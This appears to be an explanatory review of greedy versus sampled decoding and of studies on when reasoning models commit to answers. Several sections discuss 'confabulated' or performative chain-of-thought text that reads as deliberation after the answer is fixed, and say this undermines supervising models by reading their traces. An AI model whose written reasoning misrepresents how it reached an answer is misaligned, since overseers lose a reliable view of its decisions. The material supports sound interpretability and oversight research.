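# Do interpretability findings from greedy decoding of reasoning models hold under temperature sampling?

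## Greedy decoding, temperature and top-p sampling

A large language model writes text one small piece at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next piece, and a separate rule, the decoding method, uses those probabilities to choose one. Greedy decoding always chooses the most probable piece. Sampling chooses at random, giving more probable pieces a higher chance. Users mostly get sampled text, while many interpretability studies use greedily decoded text.

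The difference between greedy and sampled decoding matters most for reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before they answer. This is because changing one word early in a long chain of thought can change the reasoning that follows, and sometimes the answer. Several recent studies conclude, largely from greedy runs, that a reasoning model settles on its answer well before its written reasoning ends. Judging whether that holds for sampled text requires knowing what the decoding method changes.

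### Scores and temperature

The pieces are called tokens: words, parts of words, digits and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, which in the case of Alibaba's Qwen3 models has more than 150,000 entries. Given a prompt and whatever text already follows it, the model computes one number for each token in the vocabulary, the token's score or logit. Scores can be negative and add up to nothing in particular. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

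$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and $T$ is the temperature. Only the gaps between scores count. Token $i$ is $e^{(z_i - z_j)/T}$ times as likely as token $j$, so a temperature below 1 widens the model's preferences and a temperature above 1 flattens them. As $T$ approaches 0 the top token takes all the probability, which is why greedy decoding also goes by the name "temperature 0". (No program divides by zero; it just picks the highest score.)

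Suppose a vocabulary has four tokens with scores 2.0, 1.5, 0 and −2. At $T = 1$, the exponentials of the scores are about 7.39, 4.48, 1 and 0.14, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.568, 0.345, 0.077 and 0.010. At $T = 0.6$, dividing the scores by $T$ gives 3.33, 2.5, 0 and −3.33, and the probabilities become 0.680, 0.295, 0.024 and 0.001. Lowering the temperature therefore makes the top token 2.3 times as likely as the runner-up, up from 1.65 times. The ranking is the same at any temperature, so greedy decoding picks the first token in both cases.

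### Top-p truncation

A sampler that draws thousands of times from a vocabulary of 150,000 will now and then hit something absurd, because the many tiny probabilities in the tail add up. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) introduced a remedy under the name nucleus sampling, now usually called top-p. The sampler sorts the tokens by probability and adds them up from the top until the total reaches a threshold $p$. It throws away the rest and rescales what remains. If $V_p$ is the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$, the new probabilities are

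$$p'_i = \frac{p_i}{\sum_{j \in V_p} p_j} \ \text{ for } i \in V_p, \qquad p'_i = 0 \ \text{ otherwise.}$$

Top-p sampling keeps fewer tokens when the model is more confident. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) illustrates this with two prompts and a threshold of 0.9. After "2 + 2 =", one token may hold 99% of the probability, so only that token is kept. After "I enjoy eating", the same threshold might keep more than 50 tokens.

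With a threshold of 0.95, the four-token example works out as follows.

| Score | T = 1 | T = 1, top-p 0.95 | T = 0.6 | T = 0.6, top-p 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.568 | 0.574 | 0.680 | 0.697 |
| 1.5 | 0.345 | 0.348 | 0.295 | 0.303 |
| 0 | 0.077 | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0 |
| −2 | 0.010 | 0 | 0.001 | 0 |

At $T = 1$ the first two tokens have a total probability of 0.913, which is below the top-p threshold of 0.95, so the third token is included. At $T = 0.6$ their total is 0.975, so the third is excluded. Lowering the temperature has therefore moved probability towards the top token and made an unlikely continuation impossible. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Top-nσ*, describe the same interaction at higher temperatures, where more and more irrelevant tokens enter the top-p set. The temperature therefore doesn't fully specify how a text was sampled unless the top-p value is also reported.

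The set of tokens that can be drawn also depends on whether temperature is applied before or after top-p. *DoubtLess* (Luo and Chen, 2026) describes a sampler as applying temperature first, then top-k (a cut that keeps only the $k$ most probable tokens), then top-p. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) defines top-p as selecting the set from the model's unscaled probabilities, then applying the temperature inside that set. In the example, this second order keeps three tokens at $T = 0.6$. The third has a probability of 0.024, so the chance of drawing it at least once over fifty such steps is about 70%.

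### One greedy trace among many possible ones

Reasoning models such as Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 write their chain of thought between an opening and a closing marker, then state the answer. A trace is the full text of the chain of thought from one run on one problem. In Luo and Chen's sampled runs, Qwen3-32B's traces averaged about 6,100 tokens on AMC 2023 and 15,600 on AIME 2025, two sets of problems from American mathematics competitions.

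The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given everything before it:

$$P(y_1, \dots, y_n \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Suppose a very confident model gives the top token a probability of 0.99 at each step of a short, 1,000-token trace. Multiplying the probabilities, plain sampling has a $0.99^{1000}$ chance of reproducing the greedy trace, or about 4 in 100,000. A typical sample contains about ten tokens that greedy decoding would not have chosen, and each becomes part of the context for all later tokens.

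Truncation changes this calculation. With top-p at 0.95, a token with a probability of 0.99 is the only one left, so sampling and greedy decoding always choose the same token at those steps. They can diverge only at steps where the top token's probability is below 0.95. Thirty steps with the 0.70 to 0.30 split from the table, in a trace that is otherwise fully determined, are enough to reduce the chance of an exact match to about 2 in 100,000.

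An exact match is a strict standard, because many departures from the greedy trace only replace "so" with "therefore" and leave the argument unchanged. The arithmetic shows that the greedy trace is one unusual trace among a very large number of possible ones. Finding out whether the others have the same structure requires sampled runs.

Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step without looking ahead, so the greedy trace may not be the most probable text overall. This weakens one reason for treating it as representative of the rest. Suppose the model gives token A a probability of 0.6 and token B 0.4, and the best continuation has a probability of 0.5 after A and 0.9 after B. Greedy decoding takes A and ends with a text of probability 0.30, while the best text through B has a probability of 0.36. Other algorithms, such as beam search, search for the most probable sequence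 by extending several partial texts at once. *What Do You Get When You Cross Beam Search with Nucleus Sampling?* (2021) contrasts this kind of search with sampling. Tang and colleagues argue that because language models are probabilistic, a deterministic rule gives a biased picture of the distribution they have learned.

### Why researchers decode greedily anyway

Researchers who use greedy decoding usually do so for reproducibility. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) used it for this reason in all their main experiments on when models settle on answers, in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, while acknowledging that people typically run reasoning models with temperature sampling. *A State-Transition Framework for Efficient LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that both its model and the base model did better under sampling. It still uses greedy decoding for the main experiment, to avoid overstating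 the results or making them harder to reproduce.

Greedy decoding also removes random variation between runs. *The Communication Bottleneck* (2026) used it to test how well models write out nested expressions and read them back, and checked that choice by running one model, Phi-4, at eleven temperatures from 0 to 1 with five random seeds each. Accuracy was 35.7% at temperature 0, 30.7% at 0.4 and 13.9% at 1.0. The paper cites these results as support for greedy decoding, which scored highest and did not vary between seeds, and adds that the ranking of models would probably not change at moderate temperatures. The claim about ranking is a guess, because the sweep covered only one model. The fall in accuracy also does not carry over to long-reasoning models, which often do better with sampling.

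Greedy decoding also makes interventions easier to interpret. Suppose a researcher deletes a step from a trace and lets the model continue, to test whether the deletion changes the answer. Under greedy decoding, any change must come from the deletion, apart from small numerical differences between runs. Under sampling, the answer might have changed anyway, so the researcher needs many runs with and without the step to isolate the deletion's effect. Because greedy decoding gives one trace per problem, each problem also has a single list of steps and a single point where the answer seems to become fixed.

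Sampling many responses per question also takes more compute. *Light-R1* (2025), a report on training long-reasoning models, notes that DeepSeek, the company behind the R1 models, generates 64 responses per question to estimate accuracy. It found that with 16 or fewer, scores for the same model varied by more than 3 points between runs, compared with about 1 point with 64. An interpretability study needs compute for its measurements as well as for generating the text. Li and colleagues read the model's hidden states (the vectors that its layers pass on) at every second layer and every step of the reasoning, and their full evaluation took about 200 GPU-hours with greedy decoding. At the same rate, 64 traces per problem would take 12,800 GPU-hours.

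These are good reasons, but reproducibility here means only that a second laboratory repeating a greedy run should get the same trace and therefore the same finding. Repeating the run gives no information about the other traces the model could have written.

### What developers recommend

The developers of the most studied models advise against greedy decoding. DeepSeek recommends a temperature between 0.5 and 0.7 for the R1 series, ideally 0.6, to prevent endless repetition or incoherent output, and gives the same advice for benchmarking. It used 0.6 with a top-p of 0.95 in its own tests, according to the copy of the model card hosted by Modular. DeepSeek's website and app also use 0.6, according to FriendliAI's copy of the card for the later R1-0528 version.

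Qwen's *Quickstart* gives the same settings for Qwen3 in thinking mode, temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95, with top-k at 20. These are also the defaults in the configuration file. The guide warns, "DO NOT use greedy decoding", because it can degrade performance and cause endless repetitions. *Training-Free Prompt Selection for Efficient Reinforcement Learning With Partial Rollouts* (2026) supports this warning. It found that greedy and sampled accuracy for a distilled R1 model differed by 12 to 18 points, mainly because greedy runs got stuck in loops.

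OpenAI's open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, use a higher temperature. The example code in OpenAI's *gpt oss* repository sets the temperature to 1 and specifies no top-p. A third-party summary, *OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b/20b*, lists 1.0 as the recommended value for both temperature and top-p, and a top-p of 1.0 means no truncation. In the four-token example, sampling with these settings picks a token other than the greedy choice 43% of the time, compared with 30% at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95.

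There is therefore no single sampling condition for checking a greedy finding. A re-run at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95 matches the recommended settings for DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, but it is a milder test than gpt-oss would need. Recommendations also change between versions and are sometimes inconsistent. In *Inconsistent parameters recommendation*, the user PhilippeEiffel pointed out that the model card for the newer Qwen3.6-35B-A3B advises a temperature of 1.0 for reasoning tasks in non-thinking mode, but lists top-p as 0.95 in one place and 1.0 in another.

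### Answer commitment, and two ways to look for it

The finding from greedy decoding considered here concerns answer commitment, the point in a trace after which the model's answer no longer changes, according to a stated measure. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a sharp transition from temporary guesses to a stable, high-confidence answer, often within a single step.

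Claims of early commitment have to state their measure, because the written text alone is a poor guide to when the answer was fixed. Luo and Chen measured how much of a trace comes after the correct answer first appears. For correct runs of Qwen3-32B, the share was between 32% and 69%, depending on the benchmark. They sampled those runs at the recommended settings, so long stretches of text after the answer are clearly not an artifact of greedy decoding. But the answer can first appear as a guess that the model drops and later returns to. It may also have been fixed before it appeared in the text, which is what early commitment usually means.

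Researchers therefore probe the trace at intermediate points. An internal readout estimates the model's current answer from its hidden states or answer probabilities. To get a forced answer, researchers cut off the trace and make the model answer immediately. *CALM* (2026), for example, creates a side branch after each reasoning step, appends a short answer-inducing phrase there and samples a trial answer, leaving the main trace unchanged. A resampled continuation also starts from a chosen point, but the model continues reasoning before it answers, and researchers can sample any number of these continuations.

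All of these methods examine one run at several points. Repeating the whole run is a different exercise, in which the researcher starts again from the bare question each time and compares what comes out at the end. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, did this with three models on 160 short puzzles, comparing one greedy run with 10 to 25 sampled runs per model. The correlation between the length of the model's reasoning and human response times rose from 0.41 to 0.55 for gpt-oss-20b once he sampled and averaged. (Averaging reduces noise whatever the decoding method, so the gain need not come from sampling as such.)

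Repeating whole runs shows how much answers and trace lengths vary, but not where in a trace the answer became fixed. If a model answers 42 in all five runs of a problem, it may have settled on 42 in the first sentence of each trace or worked it out only in the last line. Five runs can also end in five different answers even though each run settled on its answer almost immediately.

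## Internal evidence that models settle on answers early

Li and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence of early commitment in greedy traces. They took internal readouts from nine open-weight models on seven benchmarks, and claim that a model often fixes its answer early and then keeps writing text that reads like deliberation. They also ran a small check at temperature 0.6. Three other studies reach related conclusions by different methods, and two of them sampled their traces.

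The nine models have between 7 and 32 billion parameters. Three are Qwen2.5 models that DeepSeek distilled from R1 by training them further on reasoning R1 had written. Li and colleagues compared these with the ordinary Qwen2.5 models of the same sizes, and also tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 27B. At least five of the nine are chat models that write a chain of thought when asked, rather than reasoning models.

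### How Belief-CoT Agreement works

A rule-based parser first splits each trace into steps at line breaks, sentence ends and words such as "therefore". On 350 traces its boundaries matched human ones fairly well (an F1 score of 0.87, where 1 is perfect). Using the human boundaries instead changed the final scores by less than 0.02.

The next task is to estimate, at the end of each step, whether the model already has the answer. After its last layer, a model normalises the hidden state and multiplies it by a matrix, the unembedding matrix, to get the token scores. The logit lens applies the same conversion to the hidden state of an earlier layer:

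$$p^{(\ell)} = \text{softmax}\big(W_U \, \text{LN}(h^{(\ell)})\big)$$

Here $h^{(\ell)}$ is the hidden state at layer $\ell$, LN is the normalisation and $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix. The result roughly approximates what the model would predict if it stopped at that layer. Li and colleagues recorded only the probability of the correct answer's token and counted the model as committed if it was above 0.3.

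They then compared this with the text. A simple search checks whether the correct answer, or a variant of it, has appeared anywhere in the trace so far. Belief-CoT Agreement (BCA) is the share of steps at which the readout and the text give the same verdict:

$$\text{BCA} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[b_t = c_t]$$

In this formula, $b_t$ is 1 if the readout at step $t$ is above 0.3, and $c_t$ is 1 if the text has stated the answer by step $t$. Suppose a trace has ten steps, the readout crosses the threshold at step 3 and stays above it, and the text states the answer at step 10. Then $b_t$ and $c_t$ match only at steps 1, 2 and 10, so BCA is 0.3. BCA would also be 0.3 if the text stated the answer at step 3 and the readout crossed the threshold only at step 10. A low BCA therefore shows that $b_t$ and $c_t$ differ at many steps, but not whether the readout crossed the threshold before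 or after the text stated the answer.

### Agreement by benchmark

Averaged over all models and benchmarks, BCA was 0.619. The choice of benchmark made much more difference than the choice of model.

| Benchmark | Task | Mean BCA | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 0.777 | 0.695–0.812 |
| BBH Tracking Shuffled Objects | Following a series of swaps | 0.754 | 0.508–0.896 |
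| BBH Logical Deduction | Ordering objects from clues | 0.718 | 0.486–0.871 |
| PrOntoQA | Formal logic | 0.678 | 0.495–0.914 |
| MATH-500 | Competition mathematics | 0.615 | 0.526–0.738 |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge questions | 0.518 | 0.128–0.916 |
| ProsQA | Finding a path through a graph | 0.272 | 0.044–0.365 |

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had a BCA of 0.342 on ProsQA, so readout and text agreed at about one step in three. The 32B distilled model scored 0.329 on the same benchmark while getting 98.3% of the answers right. Distillation had no consistent effect on BCA across benchmarks. On average it changed the score by −0.005 at 7B, +0.056 at 14B and −0.106 at 32B. Without MMLU-Pro, the drop at 32B shrinks to 0.012.

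The MMLU-Pro scores fall oddly into two groups, with four models at about 0.9 and five between 0.13 and 0.25. Qwen2.5 scored 0.895 at 7B, 0.193 at 14B and 0.897 at 32B. It is hard to believe that the relationship between thinking and writing is completely different only at 14B, so the split may come from how the measurement handles each model's answer format.

The 0.3 threshold seems to matter little. Li and colleagues tried values from 0.1 to 0.5 on eight of the models, leaving out Gemma 3 27B, and mean BCA changed by less than 0.003. However, the mean in that check was about 0.556, compared with 0.627 for the same eight models in their main results, and the paper does not explain the difference.

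### What "confabulated steps" are

Li and colleagues sorted the mismatches into five overlapping types. The most common, at 58.0% of 168,302 detections, was the confabulated step, where the readout disagrees with the text and changes by less than 0.02 from one step to the next. They interpret these steps as text the model writes after it has settled on its answer. The next most common, at 19.9%, was a large jump in the readout with no matching change in the text, which they call hidden reasoning.

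Li and colleagues examined 1,704 confabulated steps in 314 traces to address the objection that the model might be checking its answer during them. The committed answer never changed, and in 90.1% of the steps the readout moved by less than 0.001. They argue that real checking would sometimes have led to a revision. But the definition of a confabulated step nearly guarantees that the answer won't change, because it requires the readout to be almost still. A step at which the model doubted its answer and the readout dipped would not have counted as confabulated. The answer could still have changed if small movements in the readout had added up over many steps.

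Li and colleagues also flagged traces with premature convergence, where the readout locks on to the answer at least two steps before the text states it. A more serious problem with the 58.0% figure is that, by their estimate, 85.4% of confabulated steps are in traces without premature convergence, and 99.4% on MMLU-Pro. They conclude that confabulation is more than a by-product of early commitment.

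That conclusion makes it harder to see these steps as writing after commitment. If the readout leads the text by at most one step, the trace can contain only about one step at which the model has the answer but has not yet stated it. In the other mismatches, the text must already state the answer while the readout is still below 0.3, unless the text never states the correct answer. Such steps also meet the definition of confabulated, because a readout that stays near zero is as steady as one that stays near one.

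Gemma 3 27B shows that this can happen. Its design compresses output probabilities, which kept most of the detectors below their thresholds. None of its traces met the test for premature convergence, yet all 5,880 of its mismatches count as confabulated steps. Li and colleagues treat this as a quirk of one model and show that the overall share is still 56.5% without Gemma. Removing Gemma does not establish the direction of the mismatches in the other eight models.

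Models probably write some of the confabulated steps after settling on an answer early. In the 1,704 steps that Li and colleagues examined, the readout for the correct answer averaged 0.851, and in one ProsQA trace it was above 0.8 from the first step, though the model went on to write more than 30 further steps. But 1,704 is less than 2% of the roughly 103,000 confabulated steps they counted elsewhere in the paper, so the 58.0% figure is not a good estimate of how much text models write after settling on an answer.

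BCA has the same limitation. When BCA is lower, the readout tends to lead the text by more (a correlation of −0.48), so early commitment explains part of the disagreement. But BCA is almost unrelated to the share of traces in which the readout crosses the threshold by the halfway point (a correlation of 0.05). So the BCA of 0.342 for the 7B distilled model on ProsQA is not enough on its own to conclude that the model settled early.

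### Which answer the readout follows

The readout tracks the correct answer, which may differ from the model's own. Suppose a model settles on a wrong answer in its first sentence. If the readout stays low and the correct answer never appears in the text, the two match at every step, so BCA is a perfect 1.0 even though the model committed extremely early. Li and colleagues analysed correct and incorrect runs separately, which keeps difficulty from distorting the comparison, but in the incorrect runs the readout still cannot show when the model settled on its answer.

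A low readout can be misleading even when the answer is correct. In one MATH-500 trace, Qwen2.5-14B derived the minimum value of 16 at step 2, where the readout was 0.00. At step 3 it wrote that the minimum was therefore 16, and the readout was 1.00. Li and colleagues acknowledge that in mathematical derivations the logit lens may detect commitment to the answer token but miss knowledge of the solution.

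They defend the logit lens readout by comparing it with two others. Patchscopes, which inserts a hidden state into a separate prompt and has the model put its content into words, agreed with the logit lens on 75.6% of steps at middle layers. In nearly all the remaining cases, only Patchscopes found the correct answer. The tuned lens, which adds a small trained correction at each layer, agreed with the logit lens at least 99.2% of the time in the four settings tested.

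These checks are good evidence that a high reading from the logit lens is meaningful, but weaker evidence about low readings. If the logit lens misses the answer at about a quarter of steps, every miss after the text has stated the answer adds a false mismatch. Li and colleagues accept that true agreement may be higher than their BCA scores. Both comparisons also test for the correct answer, so neither is evidence about traces that end in a wrong one.

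### Cutting and corrupting the trace

A readout can only show that information is present. To test whether the later text affects the answer, Li and colleagues cut traces short. They used 2,088 traces in which confabulated steps were the only type of mismatch above a severity threshold. They cut each trace at the confabulated step with the highest readout and had the model answer using greedy decoding. For comparison, they also cut the same trace one or two steps away from that step, and at a random step.

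Cutting the trace at the confabulated step gave accuracy 2.8 percentage points higher than cutting nearby and 7.8 points higher than cutting at random. Li and colleagues argue that cutting there should not help if these steps were necessary. However, they had chosen the step at which the correct answer was most probable, and a model asked to answer there should do well whatever the step contains. They acknowledge that this choice enlarges the gap with random cuts. Both comparisons are also between places to cut, so they do not show that the model did not need the rest of the trace.

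The results for hidden reasoning add to the doubt. Li and colleagues predicted that cutting at these jumps would reduce accuracy, because the model seemed to be doing important computation there. Instead, accuracy was 4.6 points higher than with a nearby cut and 16.1 points higher than with a random one. They suggest that the jumps mark when the answer becomes fixed. That may be right, but the test gave the same result for steps they expected to be useless and for those they expected to be essential.

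The benefit of cutting at a confabulated step also depended on the task. Cutting there raised accuracy over a nearby cut by 8.0 points on Logical Deduction, 7.7 on Tracking Shuffled Objects, 4.5 on MMLU-Pro and 10.3 on ProsQA, though the ProsQA figure comes from only 39 traces. It had no effect on MATH-500 or GPQA-Diamond, and on PrOntoQA accuracy fell by 4.5 points, which could be due to chance. Li and colleagues' claim is much narrower than the 58.0% figure suggests. They conclude that late text is padding when the answer comes early, but that on heavier problems the cut removes real computation.

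A second test, donor corruption, replaced the text of one confabulated step with text of the same length from another problem and left the rest of the trace unchanged. Across 1,733 traces, this lowered accuracy by 0.2 points, indistinguishable from zero. Replacing a nearby step lowered it by 2.0 points, and replacing a random step by 2.1. On PrOntoQA, again the exception, replacing the confabulated step lowered accuracy by 8.8 points.

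The difference between 0.2 and 2 points is statistically significant, but the small effect of corrupting almost any single step may be more striking. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) offers an explanation. It found that models given a completed chain mostly copy the stated answer instead of redoing the reasoning. Donor corruption leaves the rest of the chain intact, including any stated answer, so a step that mattered when the model wrote it could seem unimportant afterwards. The study also stopped 3B and 7B Qwen2.5 models partway through grade-school maths problems and found that the answer was not fixed early.

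### Removing the answer from the hidden state

Li and colleagues also tested whether the information that the logit lens detects affects what the model writes. Each token has its own direction in the space of hidden states, given by its column in the unembedding matrix. They took the correct answer's direction, $\hat{d}$, and subtracted it from the hidden state at one layer:

$$\tilde{h} = h - \alpha\,(h \cdot \hat{d})\,\hat{d}$$

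With $\alpha = 1$, this removes the component exactly. They also tried 3, 5 and 10, which reverse the component and push the hidden state away from the answer. At $\alpha = 10$, the component is minus nine times its original value. For each setting, they reported the strength that changed the answer's probability most and counted how often the final answer switched between right and wrong.

The largest effect was in the 32B distilled model on ProsQA, where 11 of 20 answers (55%) switched after an intervention at 86% of the model's depth. In the 7B distilled model, 25% to 38% of ProsQA answers switched, depending on the layer, compared with 5% to 8% in the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B. On GPQA-Diamond, the share that switched was never above 10%.

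These results support a causal link between the answer's direction and the output, as expected, since the model needs that direction to write the answer's token. They are weak evidence about when the model settles on its answer, because a model that worked it out only in the last line would also fail if it could not write the word. At the higher strengths, some outputs broke down into repeated fragments of the answer, and these count as switches if the original answer was right. The paper reports no comparison with removing a random direction at the same strength.

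### Is reasoning most useful where agreement is lowest?

In Li and colleagues' tests of five models, reasoning before answering raised average accuracy by 41.6 points, from 27.0% to 68.6%. Across 35 combinations of model and benchmark, the gain tended to be larger where BCA was lower, with a correlation of −0.42. They conclude that reasoning helps most where the trace is the worst guide to when the model reached its answer, which would worry anyone who supervises models by reading their traces.

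The correlation depends on one benchmark. Without the five ProsQA points it is +0.09, while removing any other benchmark leaves it between −0.26 and −0.43. Li and colleagues report this and argue that ProsQA is the clearest example of the pattern, because models get almost nothing right there without reasoning and more than 94% right with it. But a trend that appears only when one dataset is included is not evidence of a general pattern. The near-zero accuracy without reasoning is also hard to reconcile with the idea that the answer is present from the start. If the models need to write the steps to solve a ProsQA problem, at least some of those steps help produce the answer.

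### Sampled traces from larger models

Early commitment also appears in sampled text. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied two much larger reasoning models at the settings the models' developers used. They sampled DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95, and gpt-oss-120b at temperature 1.0 with no truncation. They used temperature 0 only to decode the forced answers, which served as a second measure.

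Boppana and colleagues mainly used an attention probe, a small classifier that takes the hidden states of all tokens up to a chosen point, learns how much weight to give each one, and predicts which of four options the model will eventually choose, whether or not that option is correct. To find out when the text reveals the answer, they gave the same partial trace to another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and asked it to name the answer the trace was leading to or reply "N/A".

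For R1 on MMLU-Redux, a corrected set of general knowledge questions, the attention probe was right 88.0% of the time, averaged over all positions. A linear probe, which reads only one token's hidden state, was right 31.9% of the time, little better than the 28.2% for an attention probe trained on random labels. This is a reason for caution about the logit lens, which also reads a single position and could easily miss an answer the model has stored elsewhere.

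On MMLU-Redux, the probe was accurate from the beginning of the trace, well before the text revealed the answer. On the harder GPQA-Diamond, the probe and the text reader both started with low accuracy and improved together. Boppana and colleagues measured the average difference in slope between the two accuracy curves, where a value near zero means they rise at the same rate. For R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For gpt-oss-120b, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so that model still showed a noticeable gap on hard questions.

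Individual traces show the same contrast. Asked what the term "New World Order" meant, R1 went through the four options three times while the probe's confidence in one of them stayed above 90%. On a question about Python 3, the probe first predicted an answer that would be right in Python 2. At step 38, R1 brought up the difference between the versions, and the answer changed in both the text and the probe's prediction. In R1's MMLU traces, doubts and changes of direction were about half as frequent per step when the probe's confidence was high throughout (0.020 compared with 0.045). Some of the apparent deliberation therefore reflects real uncertainty.

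Boppana and colleagues tested early stopping by ending R1's reasoning as soon as the probe was 95% confident and taking the probe's prediction as the answer. On MMLU-Redux, this saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the original accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, a confidence threshold of 80% saved 50% of the tokens and kept the same share of accuracy.

These results count against the idea that greedy decoding creates early commitment. But the study has about one trace per question, so it doesn't show how much the commitment point varies between runs. R1 might settle on an answer in the first sentence of one run and halfway through the next.

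### The commitment boundary

Scalena and colleagues did collect several traces per question, 16 for gpt-oss-20b and 8 each for Qwen3-14B and Gemma 4 26B. They sampled these at temperature 0.7 and top-p 0.9 and decoded only the forced answers greedily. After each sentence they cut the trace, made the model answer and recorded its confidence, $p_i$. The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest rise:

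$$i^* = \arg\max_i \,(p_i - p_{i-1})$$

Every trace has a largest rise in confidence, so defining the boundary as that rise does not show that a sharp transition exists. Better evidence is that the largest rise in gpt-oss-20b was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Confidence after the boundary also stayed above the midpoint between its level with no reasoning and its level with the full reasoning. All comparisons use the model's own final answer, which avoids the problem that Li and colleagues have with wrong answers.

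Gemma 4 often reached the boundary after 13% to 23% of the trace, depending on the benchmark, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. Scalena and colleagues conclude that the model family matters more than task difficulty, whereas Boppana and colleagues found that difficulty mattered a great deal. Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of traces. Scalena and colleagues dropped every trace where the model could answer correctly without reasoning or where reasoning raised its confidence by less than 0.5. This filter removes many of the easy questions on which R1's reasoning looked most like a performance. The percentages therefore describe problems where reasoning helped, not typical use.

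Scalena and colleagues tested whether the text after the boundary matters by changing numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces on AIME 2025. The model kept its answer in 61% of runs when 20% of the numbers before the boundary were altered, compared with 95% when the same share was altered after it. With half the numbers altered, the figures were 27% and 72%. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the model still had the intact first part of the trace when the later numbers were changed, but had only the damaged first part when the earlier numbers were changed. Altering half the later numbers also changed 28% of answers, so the later text has some influence. Scalena and colleagues caution that it may serve purposes that cannot be detected by forcing answers.

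The paper also compares traces sampled from the same problem. Before settling, a model often favors a different answer with some confidence for a while. In gpt-oss-20b's MATH-500 traces, two samples of the same problem typically shared most of these temporary answers (a median overlap of 0.71, where 1 means identical sets), and the answers tended to appear at similar points. The paper does not make the same comparison for the boundary, so it does not show directly whether a model settles at the same stage each time.

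### Predictions from the first few tokens

The earliest signal in a greedy study comes from David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*. He ran Qwen3-8B in thinking mode and Llama 3.1 8B on 1,500 mathematics problems, half easy and half hard, with greedy decoding and a limit of 512 tokens. He then trained a linear probe on hidden states from the start of the reasoning to predict whether the final answer would be correct. After four tokens, the probe reached an accuracy of 76% and a ROC-AUC of 0.84. (ROC-AUC is the chance that the probe ranks a random correct trace above a random incorrect one, so 0.5 is guessing.)

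David interprets this as an early internal sense of whether the attempt will succeed. A model could have that sense without having an answer, since its activations could reflect that a problem is easy before it does any of the work. Difficulty alone would explain much of the result. Qwen3-8B solved 85.1% of the easy problems and 32.1% of the hard ones, so predicting success on every easy problem and failure on every hard one would be right 76.5% of the time. The probe also distinguished successes from failures within each group, with a ROC-AUC of 0.77 among easy problems and 0.72 among hard ones. But more than a third of the traces were unfinished at the 512-token limit, so even within each group the probe may partly predict which problems take too long to finish.

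Greedy decoding makes this kind of prediction easier. Before the first token of reasoning, all runs of a problem have the same hidden states. If sampled runs end in answer A 60% of the time and answer B 40% of the time, no probe at that point can be right more than 60% of the time. With greedy decoding, the prompt determines the whole trace, so a probe could in principle predict the answer perfectly, even if one different word early on would have changed the answer. David suggests pairing the probes with non-greedy decoding in future work.

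The same limit applies to *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), which looks for a yes-or-no answer in the hidden state at the last token before the reasoning starts. Its probe takes the difference between the average hidden states for "yes" and "no" and classifies a new example by where its hidden state falls along that direction. Success with such a probe is stronger evidence of a settled answer when the traces are sampled. In the sampled R1 traces of Boppana and colleagues, their probe's confidence was at least 90% from start to finish in 215 of 522 cases. That confidence roughly matched how often the probe was right, which suggests that on questions like these most sampled runs would end in the same answer.

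## The published re-run at temperature 0.6

Li and colleagues checked their greedy results against sampling in a short appendix. For each of two combinations of model and benchmark, they took 60 problems and sampled three complete traces per problem at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95, for 360 traces in all. They compared accuracy and trace length with greedy runs, and reported the unanimity rate, the share of problems on which all three samples gave the same answer.

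| Model and benchmark | Decoding | Accuracy | Trace length | Unanimity rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B on MATH-500 | Greedy | 0.667 | 2,043 | n/a |
| Llama 3.1 8B on MATH-500 | T = 0.6 | 0.600 ± 0.014 | 2,445 | 0.75 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on ProsQA | Greedy | 0.950 | 2,800 | n/a |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on ProsQA | T = 0.6 | 0.972 ± 0.016 | 2,724 | 0.93 |

The appendix does not give a unit for trace length or explain what the ± figures measure.

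Accuracy stayed within 7 percentage points of greedy decoding in both cases, so Li and colleagues think temperature does not fundamentally change how well the models reason. Llama's traces grew by 15% to 20% while its accuracy fell slightly, which they see as a sign that extra reasoning text need not contribute to the answer. They argue that the distilled model's high accuracy and 93% unanimity reinforce the view that it commits to its answer before the trace ends. They conclude that the pattern they found is "not an artifact of the decoding strategy".

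The table is not evidence for that conclusion, though the conclusion may be right. Accuracy, length and unanimity are measured on finished runs, so a model that worked out every answer in its last line could produce the same figures.

### What the re-run did not measure

For the sampled traces, the appendix doesn't report Belief-CoT Agreement (BCA), how far the readout led the text, or how many mismatches of each type occurred. The BCA of 0.342 it gives for the distilled model on ProsQA is from greedy decoding.

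The sampling check offers no direct comparison with the main results, but the paper's test of another model does. Li and colleagues repeated the full measurement on Gemma 3 12B, which was not among the original nine models. They found a mean BCA of 0.570, compared with 0.619 in the main results, and confabulated steps made up 58.1% of mismatches, compared with 58.0%.

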